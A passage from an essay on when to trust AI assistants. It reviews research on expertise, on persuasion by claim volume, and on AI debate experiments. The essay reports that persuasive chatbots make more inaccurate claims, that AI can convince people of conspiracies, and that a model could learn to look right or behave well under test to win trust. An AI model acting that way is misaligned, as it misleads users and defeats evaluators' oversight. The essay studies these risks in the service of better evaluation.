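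Hardly anyone can judge a physicist's work, but particle physics is not an island, because nuclear engineers rely on it and anyone can see whether a reactor works. Nguyen thinks the most likely islands are morality and art, and that philosophy may be another. The water dispute involves both kinds of question, since outsiders can eventually check an epidemiologist's findings but not whether the town was right to replace its pipes.

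Some philosophers have concluded that expert advice on an island is useless, because novices can't identify the experts and experts don't need advice. Nguyen disagrees, because most people are somewhere between novice and expert. For example, a student might notice that an academic advisor keeps raising arguments that seem, on reflection, better than the student's own. That is a reason to think the advisor knows more, even though the student had to use their own judgment to see it.

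People whose judgment is badly wrong may choose advisors who make it worse. A thoroughly selfish person may find Ayn Rand wise, and a racist may pick a more extreme racist as a guide. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. Even someone who carefully and sincerely looks for the best advisor can end up further from the truth. People with different values will also choose different experts, so experts can't settle their disputes.

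Something similar could happen to a user who tries several assistants and keeps the one whose moral advice seems wisest. Listening to everyone equally doesn't reliably prevent this. Nguyen describes computer simulations by Bert Baumgaertner in which equal listening brought people closer to the truth only if confident people were more often right, and otherwise the most entrenched beliefs prevailed.

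### What people lose by deferring

A person who picks the right expert may still not understand what they come to believe. Hardwig imagines learning from a leading physicist that a quark is a fundamental particle, without having any idea what a quark is. He wonders whether he could be said to know it, and suggests the knowledge might belong to the community instead of to any one member. Shevchenko's *On epistemic dependence* (2024) lists a possible gap between knowledge and understanding among the undesirable consequences of accepting such dependence uncritically.

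A resident who knows only that an expert called the water unsafe can't tell whether the warning covers a neighbor's well, or whether a new study should change anything. They can ask again, but only if they realize there is something to ask. Vaidya argues in *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking* that critical thinking has a further value, tied to forming and using what he calls a critical identity. Huemer could accept this, because his argument is only about which method gives more true beliefs.

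People are also worse at delegating work they don't understand. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth begins *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink. The expert explains that nobody can do this, and the client takes him to mean that it is possible in principle.

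Wentworth discusses the hope that AI systems could work out how to make more powerful AI safe. He expects the main obstacle to be human clients who don't know what they need, what to ask for or what is possible. The expert may guess wrongly what the client wants, or may deliver something that looks right and hide the problems. Client and expert may also each wrongly think they have understood the other. An ignorant client may not even have hired a real expert. Making the AI more capable doesn't solve any of these problems.

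The worst part is that the client often doesn't notice the failure, because people usually improve things by seeing what went wrong and fixing it.

Better design can help somewhat. Wentworth describes a plane whose pilots kept retracting the landing gear as they came in to land, because the gear lever was next to an identical one for the flaps. Putting a small rubber wheel on the gear lever solved the problem. But the designer has to know which mistakes to prevent, which again takes expertise. Wentworth mainly advises clients to learn more about the subject themselves, and he thinks even partial knowledge usually helps.

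A reviewer commenting below Wentworth's essay replies that checking an idea is easier than coming up with it, so clients can benefit from work they couldn't have done themselves. If this were mostly false, the reviewer argues, even someone who had found a correct solution couldn't convince other people of it. This is a good reply when the client has something definite to check. If an assistant says that a report on the water ignores poverty, the reader can check the report. But the reader would have to know the subject well to confirm an assistant's claim that the report leaves out nothing important.

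Wentworth also seems too pessimistic about cases like car repair, where a client who knows nothing about cars can tell whether the repair worked. The argument applies best to problems where failure stays hidden for a long time.

### Checking the answer and checking how it was produced

Researchers who study whether AI could take over AI safety research distinguish between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. A person evaluates the output when they read an assistant's report on the water and check its figures. They evaluate the process when they look into the assistant itself, including how its developer trained it and how it did on other questions. Most real evaluation mixes the two. A patient may ask a doctor to explain a diagnosis and also look up where the doctor trained. Under the fourth view, people would rely mostly on evaluating the process.

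Some questions have quick tests that make both kinds of evaluation easy. If an assistant recommends a filter, the user can measure the chemical in the filtered water the same day, and testers can build a record from hundreds of such recommendations. It is harder to find out whether the chemical lowers test scores, because good studies take years, but researchers can still collect relevant data. There is no such test for how much a town should pay to prevent a small loss in children's scores, for much of philosophy, or for many predictions about the distant future.

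For these questions, people can evaluate an output only by thinking about it, so all the limits on weighing arguments apply again. Evaluating the process doesn't solve this problem, because testers need questions with known answers to measure its reliability. They can test an assistant on easier questions and hope that its reliability carries over. For example, they could train a system on easy physics problems, test it on medium ones and use the results to guess how it will do on hard ones that they can't check.

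That guess can fail in two ways. The system may have learned to give answers that look right to people, which would work on every problem people can check and then fail on the hard ones. It might also behave well during tests to win trust. A good record on filters is therefore fairly weak evidence about how an assistant handles questions of value, even if its answers to both sound equally sensible.

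### What would justify deferring to an assistant

To earn people's trust on the water question, an assistant should show them its track record on similar questions. An overall score would hide too much, because an assistant can be excellent at chemistry and poor at judging surveys. A useful record might report that the assistant was right on 160 of 200 pollutant questions that research settled after its training ended. The record should include the failures and start again, or at least carry a warning, whenever the developer changes the model.

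The assistant's confidence should also be calibrated, so that about 80% of the claims it calls 80% likely are true. Users could then tell when to rely on it and when to look further, although people often accept an assistant's mistakes anyway. But if half the pollutants in a test are harmful, an assistant that gives each one a 50% chance of being harmful is perfectly calibrated and still doesn't help users tell which ones are. The record should therefore also show how often the assistant reaches high confidence and is right.

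When a question has no outside test, the assistant should say that its track record doesn't cover it. A confident verdict on whether a town should pay for new pipes, for example, would encourage users to defer to the assistant without good reason. The assistant would do better to explain what the answer depends on and which parts are matters of value, in enough detail for the user to ask sensible follow-up questions.

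The testers should be independent of the developers. They should keep their questions secret until the test is over, so that developers can't train on the answers, and should pick them at random from the kinds of questions people ask. They should also report how often different assistants make the same mistakes, because consulting a second or third assistant is less useful as a check if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. If the developer pays the testers and can choose which results to publish, users have the same reason for caution as they do with a drug company's studies of its own drugs.

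## Whether more arguments make judgments more accurate

Few people will look up an AI assistant's track record before they read its answer. Most will judge the answer by whether its arguments convince them, so it matters what convinces them. Psychologists have studied since at least 1980 whether people respond to the number of arguments or to their quality, and recent chatbot experiments have tested the same question with tens of thousands of participants. More arguments often persuade people more, but it is harder to tell whether they make people's judgments more accurate, because most of these experiments used questions without an agreed answer.

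### Three arguments or nine

In *The effects of involvement on responses to argument quantity and quality*, Petty and Cacioppo (1984) gave each student three or nine arguments, either strong or weak, for introducing a comprehensive exam at their university. Some students thought the exam might start the next year, while others thought it was ten years away, well after they would have left. One strong argument was that a national accrediting board would give the university its highest rating. A weak one was that making only graduate students take such exams resembled racial discrimination.

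*"Top 10" reasons* (Weaver, Hock and Garcia, 2014) reports that nine weak arguments about an exam persuaded students who would never take it more than three strong ones did. These students seemed to count the arguments. Students who might have to take the exam were persuaded more by the three strong arguments.

Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, describe how people might learn to treat length as a sign of strength if strong cases have usually come with longer and more detailed arguments. This shortcut is sensible as long as arguments take effort to find, because someone defending a false claim should run out of them sooner. A chatbot doesn't run out of arguments, so the length of its case is much weaker evidence that the claim is true.

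Other experiments gave less clear results. *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) reports that the number of arguments affected only the involved participants, who expected to discuss the topic later. They changed their minds more after six arguments than after two. That is compatible with Petty and Cacioppo's results if all six arguments were reasonably good. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* describes an experiment that got students involved by letting them vote on their final exam questions. They read three or nine arguments of moderate quality, and the number made no significant difference overall.

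*A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) explains that Petty and Cacioppo called an argument strong if people who thought about it had mostly favorable thoughts. The claim about the accrediting board counts as strong on this definition even if the board would do no such thing. The experiment therefore shows that students who cared about the answer could tell convincing arguments from unconvincing ones, but it doesn't show whether they could tell true ones from false ones.

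### When an extra argument weakens the case

Adding arguments can also make judgments less accurate. Suppose a reader knows of a good survey that favors harm from the chemical by 4 to 1, and then learns that the town has a new library. The library is equally likely whether or not the chemical does harm, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds should stay at 4 to 1. In experiments of this kind, people often become less sure. Psychologists call this the dilution effect, and *The Moral Dilution Effect* reports that it appears in product evaluations, probability judgments and predictions, as well as in judgments of moral character. Dalal, Sassaman and Zhu (2020), in *The Impact of Nondiagnostic Information on Selection Decision Making*, warn that it may affect hiring, since recruiters can now look through an applicant's LinkedIn and Facebook pages.

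One explanation is that people average the strength of the evidence when they should add it. Adding eight reasons that each score 5 out of 10 to two that each score 9 raises the total from 18 to 58 but lowers the average from 9 to 5.8. Weaver and colleagues tested this with real public health lists. They showed smokers either an official list of ten reasons to quit, which included better-smelling clothes, or only the two most serious reasons. On a seven-point scale, smokers rated their inclination to quit at 5.4 after two reasons and 3.9 after ten. When the researchers asked other people which list they would use in a campaign, 88% chose the list of ten.

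Thinking harder may not help. In a similar test with reasons to exercise, it was the students who enjoy effortful thinking who responded worse to the long list. But these two studies were small, with 34 smokers in one and 54 students in the other, and the differences only narrowly reached statistical significance, so the true effects are probably smaller than reported.

Peters and Rothbart offer another explanation for dilution in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*. They argue that irrelevant details change how typical someone seems. A person who hears that a librarian rides a motorcycle may stop expecting him to behave like other librarians. On this account, a detail that makes him seem more typical should strengthen that expectation. Some dilution may also be reasonable, because a campaigner who mentions clean-smelling clothes has perhaps run out of better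 reasons.

Averaging is a serious mistake when a case consists of many weak but independent arguments. The twelve arguments that together came to about 130 to 1 average only 1.5 to 1, so a reader who averages will feel about as sure after twelve as after one. Besides grouping weak arguments, an assistant should leave out irrelevant facts. An assistant that tries to look thorough will probably produce something like the ten-reason list.

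### What happens when a chatbot adds claims

These experiments used fixed lists. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied conversations between 76,977 British adults and 19 AI models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model that tried to persuade them of a particular position, and then rated the statement again.

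The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions, such as telling stories or appealing to the participant's moral values. The instruction to provide plenty of facts and evidence was the most effective, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point.

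They then counted claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim went with another 0.30 points of persuasion. Claim density explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between the experimental conditions, and 75% when they looked only at models that AI companies had fully trained themselves. (These percentages concern differences between conditions. They don't explain why one participant moved more than another in the same condition.)

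The number of claims can't fully explain persuasion. In one experiment, a second model picked the most persuasive of at least twelve draft replies at every turn. Averaged over two open models, one small and one large, this added 1.15 claims per conversation and 2.32 points of persuasion. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 of those points. Perhaps the second model also picked better claims or better ways of presenting them.

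An automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But accuracy fell when models were instructed to provide facts. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% under the other instructions to 62%. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

In the 500 conversations that the researchers expected to be most persuasive, the AI made 22.1 claims on average, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. The averages over all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. The conversations expected to be most persuasive therefore contained six or seven inaccurate claims on average, compared with about one overall, and about three times as many accurate claims.

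The false claims seem to have been a by-product of saying more. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues also found no sign, across all the conditions, that inaccurate claims persuaded people beyond adding to the total number of claims.

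The number of claims per message may be rising. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reused the persuasion instruction and 60 of the political positions from the 2025 experiments, and counted 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in 2025. The newer model is the most obvious explanation, though the comparison wasn't controlled.

### Against champion debaters

If chatbots persuade by volume, they should out-persuade even very skilled people, since nobody can type facts as fast as a chatbot can. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in four experiments with 6,923 participants, without telling them whether they were chatting with a person or an AI.

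The human persuaders included 132 ordinary people, 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament, 19 professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the political issues, had about eight paid hours to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Ordinary people moved participants by 4.7 points, canvassers by 6.9, tournament performers by 7.2, debaters by 8.3 and the AI systems by about 13. Among participants who started out opposed, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up in favor, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

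Next, 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They could practice against the AI, see which of their old conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterward they wrote longer messages, made more claims, and moved people by 9.7 points. The improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

The researchers also limited the AI's messages to roughly the length of the debaters' messages and made it wait about as long as a debater took to write one.

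| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Claims per conversation | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | about 3 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | about 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 | about 12 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | about 37 | 0 |

(The debaters' claim counts are worked out from the reported increase after coaching, which was 1.6 claims or 54%.)

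The slowed AI lost its whole advantage and was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Participants also rated it about 12 points lower out of 100 on both the strength of its arguments and how much it taught them. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed talking to it fell by roughly half as much.

The unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, which take eight minutes to read at Brysbaert's average speed. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. At that length, 37 claims is one every 23 seconds, which leaves too little time to look each one up.

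However, the restriction changed message length, speed and the number of claims all at once, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. In the table, the slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but persuaded people no better. Judging by how much persuasion fell when the AI went from 37 claims to 12, the debaters should have trailed the slowed AI by over three points. They may have made up the difference in another way, such as by better sensing what the other person needed to hear. Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable difference between humans and AI after adjusting for the number of claims, although the estimate slightly favored the humans when the slowed AI was included.

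In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity. The AI, which gave concrete facts about what donations achieve, raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for the canvassers.

### Whether people noticed the false claims

Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was giving them false information. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion. Participants who heard more claims felt they had learned more, whether the claims were accurate or inaccurate.

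In Hear This Idea's *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works*, the philosopher Dan Williams argues that misinformation has no reliable surface marks, because a claim's truth depends on the world and not on how the claim reads. A false statistic about hospital waiting times looks just like a true one. Some people may know the subject well enough to tell them apart, but the AI's lead over human persuaders was only a little smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0.

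The result is a problem for the view that people do much of their weighing implicitly. Participants may well have combined dozens of claims into an overall impression without being able to list them. But they apparently gave false claims about as much weight as true ones, so combining more claims wouldn't have made the impression more reliable. Kahneman and Klein's conditions explain why, since hardly anyone gets regular feedback on political statistics.

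If a company trains an assistant on users' ratings of how much they learned, the training will reward the assistant for making more claims, whether or not they are true. The company would have to check the claims separately.

When Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, most of the persuasion had worn off. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared too. A single conversation with a persuasive chatbot probably does little lasting harm or good, but people may talk to chatbots every day, and nobody has measured what months of such conversations do. People may also have forgotten the true claims along with the false ones, so the fading doesn't show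 that they corrected their mistakes.

### Why more claims might persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues leave open three explanations. Each claim may add a little to the case. A longer conversation may be more likely to include the one argument that persuades a particular person. Or people may take a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, as Petty and Cacioppo's uninvolved students seem to have done.

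What an assistant should do depends heavily on which explanation is right. If people add up claims, the assistant can help by supplying more true and independent ones from every side. If a single argument produces the effect, the assistant should find that argument and leave out the other 36. If people mostly respond to the number of arguments, extra ones will mislead them whenever the weaker side has more of them.

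Existing results count against the idea that each claim adds the same amount of persuasion. Going from 12 claims to 37 raised persuasion from about 10 points to about 14, but it should have risen to about 30 if each claim had added equally. The single-argument explanation fits better. If each claim has a 10% chance of being one that moves a given person, 12 claims will include at least one that does 72% of the time, and 37 claims will 98% of the time, an increase of about a third. But persuasion would also level off if later claims repeated earlier ones or if participants got tired of reading.

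The follow-up survey is weak evidence against the idea that people just counted arguments. Opinions that people form without much thought usually fade faster, but the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the human persuaders'.

A better test would separate what people read from what they believe about the size of the case. Researchers could prepare forty claims on one issue and assign people to four groups:

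- The first group reads all forty claims.
- The second reads only the claim most likely to move each person, judging from their earlier answers.
- The third reads four claims picked at random.
- The fourth reads four random claims and learns that there are 36 more, without seeing them.

If one argument accounts for the persuasion, a single well-chosen claim should persuade nearly as well as all forty. If people respond to the number of claims, those who read four and are told about the other 36 should change their views much more than those who read four and are told nothing. If each claim adds to the effect, reading all forty should persuade far more than any other condition. The hardest part would be choosing the right claim for each person, because a poor choice would make the single-argument explanation look false even if it were true. The researchers could estimate how good their choices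 were by asking people in the first group which claim had persuaded them most.

Researchers should also use questions with known answers, and give some people true claims and others false ones, so that the experiment measures accuracy as well as persuasion. They can vary the number of claims separately from length. In *Just the Facts* (2026), which studied conversations about conspiracy theories, the ordinary AI wrote 1,226 words and made about 26 claims per conversation. A concise version wrote 588 words and made about 18 claims. A version meant to argue without facts wrote 829 words, more than the concise one, but made only about seven claims.

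### When more information helps

Persuasion by volume can still leave people better informed. Most of the claims in these experiments were accurate, and many participants presumably knew few of them beforehand. Williams points out in the Hear This Idea interview that people can reason well and reach false conclusions because they saw selective or misleading evidence. If that is a common cause of false beliefs, better evidence should often correct them.

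The best-known support for this comes from Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. About 2,200 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo over three rounds. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later. By contrast, about 60% of the effect on political opinions in the 2025 experiments disappeared within a month. The effect on conspiracy beliefs may have lasted because the AI answered each person's own evidence. Someone who has seen why a particular photo or document doesn't prove anything may find it hard to rely on it again.

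These conversations probably did make people's beliefs more accurate, since most of the theories were presumably false. But *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, a 2026 paper by Costello and colleagues, reports that the method also works in reverse. So an AI doesn't make people's beliefs more accurate just by making many claims. The outcome depends on what its operator wants and how carefully the AI sticks to the facts.

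Requiring advocates to stick to true facts helps people judge a question most when the evidence is lopsided. Suppose there are a hundred relevant true facts about whether a town should replace its pipes, of which 60 favor replacing them and 40 don't. An AI arguing for either side could make 37 true claims, so hearing that many from one of them is almost no evidence about which side has the better case. By contrast, an advocate for the claim that the Moon landings were faked would very quickly run out of true and relevant facts, while the other side could go on for hours.

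An assistant meant to inform people should therefore tell them how it chose its claims. On the pipes, it could report that it found 60 facts on one side and 40 on the other. Alternatively, a second AI could argue the opposite case, which researchers have tried with human judges.

### Looking it up

Teachers and librarians usually advise people who doubt a claim to look for more information themselves. Aslett and colleagues (2024) tested this advice in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. They asked people to judge recent news articles, some of them false, and encouraged some participants to search online first. Across five experiments, searching made people more likely to believe the false articles.

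The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sources. A dozen unreliable sites may repeat a false story within a day or two, before anyone has rebutted it. Someone who searches for the story's wording will find those sites and may mistake them for independent confirmation. This is the same mistake as counting twelve reports of one survey as twelve surveys, although here the reader tried to check the story.

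The finding is about newly published false articles that people came across. Searching probably works much better for older questions with good sources, so the finding isn't a reason to stop searching. Luettgau and colleagues (2026) report that people gain about as much political knowledge from talking to an AI as from searching the internet themselves, so both can teach people something when the material is available.

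An assistant that searches the web for a user can make the same mistake, only faster. If it finds five sites repeating yesterday's story about the water, it should check whether they all copied one source before mentioning the number. If it finds no reliable source confirming or refuting the story, it should tell the user that nobody seems to have checked it yet.

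## Whether debate and decomposition help human judges

Researchers have tested whether hearing the other side protects people from being misled by a one-sided case. In their experiments, two debaters defend opposite answers to a question before a human judge. Other judges get a consultancy instead, in which a single adviser is assigned at random to defend either the correct answer or an incorrect one. These debates are much simpler than the ones theorists have designed, because the debaters exchange a few short speeches and don't divide the question into smaller and smaller parts.

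Debate helped people judge short arguments in most of these experiments, though sometimes only a little. The best evidence about long arguments is the fifteen-hour Rootclaim debate on the origin of COVID-19, which produced a clear verdict but didn't settle the question.

### Stories the judge couldn't read

The first experiments found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), writers defended a right or wrong answer to a question about a science fiction story of about 5,000 words, using at most 500 characters and a few quotations. The 194 judges, who worked online, had 90 seconds with the story before answering. The quotations helped them, but the arguments had no clear further benefit.

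A single pair of speeches is a limited form of debate, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added rebuttals and gave judges up to five minutes in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Judges answered 74.8% of the questions correctly without arguments, 72.8% with arguments, and 72.2% with both arguments and rebuttals.

Debate did better when judges couldn't see the story at all. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* describes an experiment in which the debaters were mostly students from New York University's debate team. They could quote from the story, and the software highlighted genuine quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, and the debates used about two-thirds as many words.

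Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the students with AI models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Judges who saw only the question got 60% right, compared with 78% after a consultancy and 88% after a debate. People who can read the stories score about 89% on hard questions of this kind. A debate transcript had at most 900 words, so a judge could do nearly as well after reading a debate for four minutes as after reading the story for twenty.

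Hiding the story from judges probably explains much of the difference from the earlier experiments. Parrish's judges could look for the relevant passage themselves, and those in the comparison group already had the best quotations. In the later experiments, judges knew only what the debaters told them about the story. The debaters searched it for them, which is useful to anyone with more to read than they have time for. This worked partly because judges could trust the quotations, since a program can check whether a sentence appears in a story. Checking whether someone ran a survey properly is much harder.

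The judges' mistakes suggest that better debaters would help. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after debates between people, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In a third, the judge had stopped the debate too soon. By contrast, about half of the wrong verdicts after consultancies came from consultants hiding the relevant evidence, and a more skillful consultant would presumably hide it better. Khan and colleagues found with AI judges that selecting more persuasive speeches raised accuracy in debates and lowered it in consultancies.

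### Claims about COVID-19

The stories were fiction, so the judges had no opinions about them beforehand. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which people already disagreed. From 650 candidates they recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. The judges assessed claims that experts had already checked against scientific articles, for example that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. (Someone who firmly believes in masks may get this wrong.)

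Each judge gave an answer, spent three rounds with either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or one copy acting as a consultant, and then answered again. Judges could ask questions along the way. Sessions took about eleven minutes, and there were 448 of each kind.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
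| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, but a consultant made mainstream judges less accurate and skeptical judges somewhat more accurate. Debate's final lead over consultancy was therefore 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 among skeptical ones, and the smaller lead could be due to chance. These figures do not show that debate helps people with mainstream views more than it helps skeptics.

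The consultants were persuasive whether or not they were right. Judges who started out wrong switched 75% of the time when a consultant correctly disagreed with them, and judges who started out right still switched 51% of the time when a consultant wrongly disagreed. Judges were thus only about 1.5 times as likely to switch when the consultant was right, so being persuaded was weak evidence that the consultant was right.

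Debate also made the judges' confidence ratings more accurate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The judges did worse than this after consultancies, scoring 0.335, and slightly better after debates, scoring 0.231.

### Unfamiliar technologies, and voting

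*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports the largest recent experiment, which involved 507 people and ten scientific developments that most people know little about. One was mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about their topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed might misjudge a more specific statement about American policy toward them.

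Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the specific statement, and accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. After consultancies, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. The debate percentages match 38 and 53 correct answers from 92 judges. The experiment is good evidence that debate corrected mistakes, but with so few judges the final figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so it is weak evidence that they ended up better than chance. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and didn't have specialists check them.

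A separate group read a debate on one statement and then judged a different statement on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time. The researchers suggest that the benefit of the debate carried over, but the result is also compatible with guessing.

The best results came from combining several judges. The researchers put the judges into groups and counted votes using their existing answers. Groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, but the final percentages differ by only two groups out of 72, so it isn't clear that the weighting helped. The accuracy after debate is roughly what we would expect from majority voting. If three judges are each right 57.6% of the time and err independently, the majority will be right about 61% of the time.

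Other judges discussed the debate in small groups for up to ten minutes, but this did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Mercier's groups did much better on logic puzzles, perhaps because a member who solves a puzzle can prove the answer. Nobody in the groups discussing mirror life could prove anything about it, and a confident mistake may have sounded as convincing as a correct answer. An assistant that serves many users could collect their verdicts separately and combine them before users see one another's views.

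AI judges gained less than people did. Of five commercial models that started without planted beliefs, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models probably already had most of the facts, so the debate could add little and might mislead them.

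### A harder comparison

Consultancy is a weak baseline for debate. The consultant is wrong half the time by design, so a judge who always accepts its answer will be right half the time. Real assistants are right much more often on most questions, so accepting their answers is a stronger strategy.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used a more realistic setup. Its 192 participants answered questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could consult an AI model, which they were told was usually but not always right. The model alone got 75% of the questions right. People who chatted with it got 69%, and people who first read its arguments for both answers got 73%. The difference between the two groups was too small to be reliable, and neither group beat the model.

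The arguments helped people on questions where the model was wrong, which is where they most need help, but also made them more hesitant to follow the model when it was right. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, showing the case against every answer could easily do more harm than good, so it may be better to show it only for answers another system has flagged as doubtful.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested AI judges on programming and logic problems, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. In the other two, the judge did less checking once a critic had spoken. This difference may help in deciding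 when to add a critic.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference in these tests, and one independent criticism gave nearly all the benefit. If this also held for people, it would save human readers a good deal of time, but nobody has shown that it does. The single round of arguments that Parrish's judges read didn't help them.

### Fifteen hours on one question

The arguments in all these experiments were very short. In the mirror life debates, each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, a limit the researchers chose to keep people's attention. A whole debate was at most 600 words, or two and a half minutes of reading. The hundred thousand words about the town's water are more than 160 times as long, and the judge of a 600-word debate doesn't have to remember what somebody claimed four hours earlier.

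The Rootclaim debate did require it. Saar Wilf had offered to bet $100,000 on any of his company's conclusions, one of which was that the virus came from a laboratory. Peter Miller, a programmer with no debating experience, took the bet, and each man put up the full sum. The blogger Scott Alexander watched all fifteen hours and describes them in Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*. (He also held the stakes, for a fee of $1,000.)

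The two sides agreed on two judges, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur trained in bacteriology and immunology and an applied mathematician who had worked on viruses. Each received $5,000 for about a hundred hours of work. The debate took fifteen of those hours. The judges spent the rest checking what the debaters had said and writing their decisions, so even for experts, assessing the arguments took several times as long as hearing them.

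Miller's main argument was that the first five officially confirmed patients all sold goods at Wuhan's Huanan seafood market, and that half of the next forty cases had links to it. The market also sold raccoon dogs, which can carry coronaviruses. Wilf's side pointed out that Wuhan has an unusually large coronavirus laboratory. They also stressed the virus's furin cleavage site, which helps it infect the human airway. The site comes from twelve extra genetic letters that the virus's closest known relative lacks, and the laboratory had been part of a proposal to add such sites to bat viruses.

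Much of the debate consisted of replies to replies. Wilf mentioned a Mr. Chen, who had apparently fallen ill on December 8, before the first market case, and had no connection to the market. Miller answered that Mr. Chen had gone to the hospital that day for his teeth and caught the virus there a week later. Wilf replied that this came from a single anonymous interview. The debate had by then narrowed to a small, definite question, as the theory of debate intends, but the judges couldn't settle it by direct inspection.

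Other arguments affected many of these small questions at once. Miller said that the number of infections doubled every 3.5 days. An outbreak that began four weeks earlier would have had eight more doublings, and so 256 times as many cases by January, which somebody would have noticed. If he is right, every report of a much earlier case is probably mistaken. Wilf replied that the virus might have spread more slowly at first. A judge who assessed the early cases one at a time, without the doubling argument in mind, would have given them too much weight. Dividing the debate into small questions therefore wouldn't have been enough.

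### How the evidence became odds

Both sides started with how often pandemics come from animals and from laboratories, then multiplied by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. The market shows how far apart people could end up on a single fact:

| Whose estimate | Chance of a first cluster there if the virus came from animals | Chance if it came from the laboratory | Ratio in favor of animals |
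|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | close to certain | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 1 |
| Alexander | about 25% | about 1 in 2,000 | 500 to 1 |
| Wilf | under 3% | at least 1% | under 3 to 1 |

Miller reasoned that about one Wuhan resident in 10,000 worked at the market, so an outbreak that began elsewhere had a 1 in 10,000 chance of first appearing there. Wilf thought an outbreak could naturally become visible in a crowded, badly ventilated market with 10,000 visitors a day, and that a virus from animals could have started in many other places, such as restaurants. Alexander began at 10,000 to 1, divided by four because of Wilf's point about other places, then divided by five because Wilf disagreed so confidently. The division by five was a sort of deference, and it changed Alexander's answer more than any particular argument about the market did.

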